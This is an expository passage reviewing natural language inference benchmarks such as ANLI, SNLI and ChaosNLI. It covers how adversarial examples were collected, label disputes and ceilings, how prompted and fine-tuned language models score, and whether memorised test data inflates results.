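Using several models makes a corpus less dependent on any one of them. A fourth round of ANLI, for which collection had begun, used two models with different designs. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a later version of the platform that let researchers add their own models to the group that writers try to defeat. This would reduce the bias, but no group of current models can represent those that researchers haven't built yet.

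Kiela and colleagues report a cost of about $1.00 per checked ANLI example, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and argue that a longer-lasting test may be worth the price. ANLI has lasted longer than MultiNLI, whose best score reached about 92% within four years. After seven years, the best of the 2026 scores on ANLI is 77.9%. But researchers mostly use ANLI as a fixed benchmark, and the 2026 scores come from its original three rounds rather than new ones written against current models.

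The bias against RoBERTa matters less when comparing today's language models with each other, because annotators did not write ANLI's examples to fool any of them. But it makes RoBERTa's ANLI scores a poor baseline for measuring how much models have improved since 2019.

### What makes ANLI hard

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist tag the inferences behind all 3,200 development pairs, which took several hundred hours. Each pair could have several tags.

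| Needed to find the label | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or reasoning from outside the pair | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic inferences (negation, word meaning, comparison) | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Working out what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Wordplay, implied meaning or rearranged grammar | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |

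Williams and colleagues suggest that pairs depending on numbers became less common partly because later models had learned to handle them. The new genres better explain the large drop in round 3. The shares reported for each genre imply that about 40% of that round's Wikipedia pairs still depended on numbers, similar to the share in earlier rounds.

Label disputes also affected ANLI's collection. Across the three rounds, the models' labels differed from the writer's on 18.5% of hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 9.5%. They did not confirm nearly half of the apparent errors, so without this check ANLI would have contained many doubtful labels.

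The surviving labels seem fairly sound. The linguist disagreed with about 2.6% of them and thought that roughly another 3% of pairs could have more than one label. This suggests that the labels are good enough to allow accuracy well above current scores, although someone who can see a label while explaining it may be inclined to accept it. Some labels have also become outdated. One hypothesis, labeled an entailment in 2019, is that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of films from 1978 and 2004, is "both 41 years old and 15 years old," which is now false.

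### What low ANLI scores show about SNLI

ANLI's low scores don't show that SNLI's plateau comes from limited linguistic variation, because the two corpora differ in too many ways. The largest difference is that ANLI selects for model errors. In round 2, the RoBERTa models' predictions matched the writer's label on 83.4% of hypotheses and were confirmed errors on 8.1%. Excluding the unconfirmed cases, their accuracy was about 91%, even though the writers were trying to fool them. This figure is rough, since nobody checked the labels of the pairs that the models seemed to get right, but it is close to RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MultiNLI. Most of the fall to 19.3% on round 2's test set came from discarding the hypotheses that the models classified correctly.

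The sentences differ as well, but not in a way that favours the limited-variation explanation. Nie and colleagues counted common features in each corpus.

| Share of development sentences (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises over 20 words | 14 | 37–39 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Hypotheses with numbers | 4 | 8–9 | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Hypotheses with negation | 1 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
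| Hypotheses with modal verbs | under 1 | 13–14 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Hypotheses with quantifiers | 3 | 16–17 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Hypotheses with pronouns | 7 | 20–24 | 9 | 7 | 13 |

The hypotheses in ANLI's round 2 contain less negation and fewer modal verbs, quantifiers and pronouns than MultiNLI's, and the premises come from a single source. Yet RoBERTa-large, trained on all the data, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 48.9% on round 2. A wider range of grammar or genre can't explain that gap. Longer premises, arithmetic, outside knowledge and the selection of examples that a model had gotten wrong may explain some of it.

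An experiment also suggests that ANLI's labels depend more on fine detail than SNLI's do. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the sentences with graphs of simple facts before a model classifies them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI. Adding 600,000 ordinary training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points.

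The rise in ANLI scores is more informative about SNLI than ANLI's low starting point. Between 2021 and 2026, the best reported accuracy rose by almost 20 points on ANLI and by 1.6 points on SNLI. Models evidently kept getting better at inference after SNLI scores had levelled off. This suggests that a general halt in progress did not cause SNLI's plateau. The pattern is consistent with SNLI having little room left for improvement, or with few researchers still trying to beat its record.

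## Large language models tested on SNLI

Large language models provide another test of whether narrow training data limits accuracy on SNLI. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while SNLI's training pairs contain about 12 million words. If gaps in those pairs were the main reason accuracy levels off near 95%, training on so much varied text should fill most of the gaps, and language models should beat the record of 94.7%.

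No large language model seems to have beaten the SNLI record, possibly because of how researchers use these models. In prompting, a model receives the question with a few solved examples at most, and its parameters stay the same. In fine-tuning, it trains on thousands of labelled pairs, as all the SNLI record holders did. A prompted model has therefore had little chance to learn SNLI's labelling conventions. For example, SNLI labels a race car starting up in front of a crowd and a man driving down a lonely road as a contradiction. A prompted model may answer neutral, because a short prompt doesn't establish that both sentences describe the same photo.

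### Six models from 2024

In November 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and two larger Mixtral models. All six were base models, which are trained to predict the next token but not to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a premise, a hypothesis and three lettered answers, and the model's answer was the letter to which it assigned the highest probability. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

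Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. One example raised accuracy sharply, the gains became small after three or four, and accuracy levelled off at around ten. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on every benchmark except αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about as well as the largest model. SNLI could therefore still distinguish between prompted models in 2024, although it could no longer distinguish between the best fine-tuned ones. The top scores on the easier benchmarks were between 80% and 90%.

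Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. After training, the one with 8 billion parameters still did no better than chance on SNLI. The released Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on over seven times as much text, scored about 70%. Its training text also differed in content, but the comparison suggests that a model can learn a good deal about inference from general text.

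Scores from prompting are imprecise, however. In *MERGE*, changing the examples in the prompt while keeping its format the same shifted Llama 3.1 8B's SNLI accuracy by more than the SNLI record has risen since 2019. Dikaios and colleagues found that even the label of a single example affects most small models' accuracy, and that entailment examples work best.

Some models also misuse the labels. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports testing small models on 42,000 artificial inference problems without first showing them examples. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave the same answer to nearly all of the problems, while Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini followed the task reliably. A low SNLI score may therefore be weak evidence that a model misunderstood the sentences.

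Ignatev and colleagues cite a score of about 90% on SNLI for Mistral-7B as an example of prompting. That looks too high for prompting, given how the similar-sized Llama performed, and more likely comes from a fine-tuned version.

### What 10,000 SNLI pairs add

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) give the best direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2% of the training set, and averaged results over five runs. They compared the models with older classifiers trained on all of SNLI. The outside tests in the table come from other datasets, including harder ones such as ANLI and WANLI and easier ones such as MultiNLI.

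| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI (%) | Harder outside tests (%) | Easier outside tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None (prompted) | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None (prompted) | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | All | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
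| DeBERTa-large | All | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning halved GPT-4o-mini's error rate on SNLI but lowered its accuracy on the harder outside tests by about five points, and Gemini's by 11. The models therefore learned something specific to SNLI rather than getting better at inference in general. This could include how annotators interpret "definitely true", the assumption of a shared scene, and annotation artifacts. The experiment can't show which of these they learned, because any of them would raise accuracy on SNLI without helping much elsewhere.

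Broad pretraining replaced a great deal of SNLI data. In Park's experiments, BERT reached only 79.0% with 7,500 human-labelled pairs. But pretraining did not raise SNLI accuracy above the usual level. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored within 0.7 points of RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on SNLI, although they scored 11 to 23 points higher on the harder outside tests. If most of the remaining SNLI errors came from missing knowledge of varied English, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini should have scored higher on SNLI too. They saw so few SNLI pairs, however, that more training on them might still have raised their scores above those of the other two models.

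Stacey and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping its size fixed. They replaced up to 1,500 of GPT-4o-mini's 10,000 SNLI training pairs with short machine-written pairs from other domains. The model's average on the easier outside tests rose from 79.6% to 83.3%, while its SNLI accuracy stayed at 92.5%. Longer and more complex pairs raised the harder tests' average by 1.3 points and lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. As in the larger experiments with generated data, more variety helped on other corpora but made almost no difference on SNLI.

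Fine-tuned models beat prompted ones by much more on some other datasets. Dikaios and colleagues list 92.2% on MultiNLI for a fine-tuned T5 and 70.1% for a prompted Flan-T5, a later version of T5 trained to follow instructions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* cites a 2024 experiment by Sadat and Caragea on sentences from computer science papers, in which fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 score of 77.2 and prompted Llama 2 had 51.8.

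Those gaps are now out of date. In the November 2026 tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, OLMo 3 32B came within about three points of the best fine-tuned score on MultiNLI. Some models ranked very differently on MultiNLI and ANLI. Grok 4.7 was the best of the eight models on ANLI but second-worst on MultiNLI, while OLMo 3 7B was last on ANLI but close to the top on MultiNLI. One plausible reason is that some models have learned MultiNLI's conventions from examples in their training data, while others apply a stricter standard of entailment.

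No comparable SNLI scores seem to exist for the leading models of 2026. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had reported an inference score at release, and that score was for ANLI. Developers of newer models don't appear to report inference scores either.

### Disputed pairs and reasoning models

More recent results exist for ChaosNLI, which has 100 new votes on each of 1,514 disputed SNLI pairs. The next table compares six models from 2024 with the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020.

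| Model | Original SNLI labels (%) | New majority labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 78.7 |

The two best language models gained about three points when the researchers used the new labels, which suggests that flawed labels had lowered their scores. Flawed labels don't explain why they trailed RoBERTa, though, because nearly all of RoBERTa's lead over the largest Llama comes from the 1,136 pairs where the new panel confirmed the old label. Llama was right on about 71% of these pairs and RoBERTa on about 86%. On the other 378 pairs, where the old and new majority labels differ, Llama chose the new label about 210 times and the old one about 168 times, assuming it always chose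 one of the two. RoBERTa's split was almost the same, at 218 and 160.

The largest Llama's accuracy was often close to the maximum on pairs with nearly unanimous human votes and fell steadily as the votes became more divided. The smallest Llama showed this pattern less clearly. Larger models' probabilities were also closer to the human votes, though not as close as a second group of people's votes would be.

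Newer models score considerably higher on the same pairs. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning chain before they answer. They checked each model's top answer before and after this reasoning, presumably against the new majority labels.

| Model | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) |
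|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 54.5 | 75.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.6 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 61.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 76.6 | 77.7 |

The models' scores spanned 22 points before reasoning and less than three afterwards. With 1,514 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the final scores are hard to tell apart. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model trained on SNLI, scored a similar 78.7%.

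A model that scores 77% on SNLI pairs whose original annotators split three to two probably agrees with the majority label slightly more often than another human annotator would. An average reader would choose that label for about 74% of these pairs. This estimate assumes the same invented mix of easy and disputed pairs that gave SNLI a 95.0% ceiling, but it fits the idea that much of the remaining error on these pairs comes from differences in interpretation.

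More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more likely to choose the majority human label. On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, five of the seven models were less accurate after reasoning. Chen and colleagues also gave each model's written reasoning to the others. On the SNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 98.6% of the variation in final accuracy, but only 22.2% of the variation in how far a model's probabilities were from the human votes. The choice of model receiving the text accounted for 67.7% of the variation in that distance. Reasoning mostly determines which answer a model ranks first and has much less effect on how the model divides its confidence among the answers.

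### Reading the errors

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama got wrong and found at least some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit," and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. Llama answered neutral, as did 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 voters, while the other 69 chose contradiction. In another, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign "the best". MultiNLI's label is neutral, but Llama and 66 of the 100 voters chose entailment, perhaps because the hypothesis would follow if there were only two campaigns.

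This analysis is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Some ambiguity" is an easy standard to meet, and the examples that Madaan and colleagues print all come from ChaosNLI, which selected pairs with narrow majorities. If the other errors also came from ChaosNLI, some ambiguity was almost guaranteed. Even in a random sample of 40 errors, finding no plain mistakes would be compatible with plain mistakes making up about 7% of all errors. Ambiguity can also help a model, as when Llama got credit for answering contradiction on a pair where 48 voters chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction.

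Stacey and colleagues provide a better comparison, and they use SNLI itself. One researcher disagreed with the labels of 54% of 50 SNLI training pairs that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had misclassified. That share was 24% for pairs on which the model was most uncertain and 4% for ordinary training pairs. With 50 pairs, the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a second reader might have judged some labels differently.

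The difference between 54% and 4% is still far too large to be due to chance, so a strong model's apparent errors on SNLI contain a much higher share of bad labels than the corpus as a whole. The share is probably lower on the test set, where every label had five votes. Training GPT-4o-mini on more of these misclassified pairs didn't help either. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI and from 79.6% to 78.6% on the easier outside tests.

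### Memorised test pairs

SNLI's test pairs and labels have been public since 2015, so a language model may have seen them during pretraining. This contamination would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why prompted models fall short of the record. Without it, they might fall even further short.

Madaan and colleagues tested for contamination by measuring how much of each benchmark item overlapped with the training text in sequences of eight tokens. They compared accuracy on the full benchmark with accuracy on the items that had little or no overlap. If a model scored 85% overall and 80% on those items, for example, the estimated gain from contamination would be five points. They found a lot of overlap for SNLI but virtually no gain.

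That result is less reassuring for SNLI than for some other benchmarks. The researchers used the two models they had trained from scratch, and the smaller one was only guessing on SNLI, so there was no gain to detect. The larger one provides evidence, but only about its own training text. The method also mostly detects premises, which come from a public collection of captions, because many hypotheses are too short to contain a sequence of eight tokens.

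Even a model that has memorised the labelled pairs may not benefit much. In *Data Contamination* (2022), researchers pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled training and test examples from a task, then fine-tuned it on the same training examples. They compared its accuracy on test examples it had seen and ones it hadn't. Having seen an example could help, depending on the model's size and how often the example appeared, but memorising it didn't guarantee a better score. Today's models are far larger than BERT, so the effect could be stronger.

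Contamination matters most for any future score above the label ceiling. A model that had memorised the test set would reproduce its flawed labels along with the sound ones, and could score 98% or 99%. Such a score would be evidence of memorisation, even though it would look like a breakthrough.

### Fine-tuning a current model

The language-model results weaken the claim that SNLI's narrow training data causes the plateau. Models with far broader training reach about the same accuracy after fine-tuning, and more varied fine-tuning data improves results on other tests rather than on SNLI. The results fit the label explanation better, since errors cluster on disputed pairs and bad labels are common among them. Model limitations could still contribute to the plateau, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small, inexpensive models even at release, and the larger version of UnitedSynT5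 did better on SNLI than the smaller one.

Nobody has reported fine-tuning one of the strongest current models on all of SNLI. Stacey and colleagues paid about $5 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs, so the full training set would cost around $275 at the same rate. A larger model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter a well-funded laboratory. Newer scores are therefore more likely missing because of a lack of interest than because of the expense.

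An informative experiment would need newly written pairs as well as the public test set, with enough votes on each pair to identify disputed labels. If the model scored about 95% on the public test and nearly 100% on new pairs with undisputed labels, the label ceiling would explain almost all the remaining errors. If it missed several percent of the undisputed pairs, researchers could check whether the missed pairs contained patterns rare in SNLI's training data.
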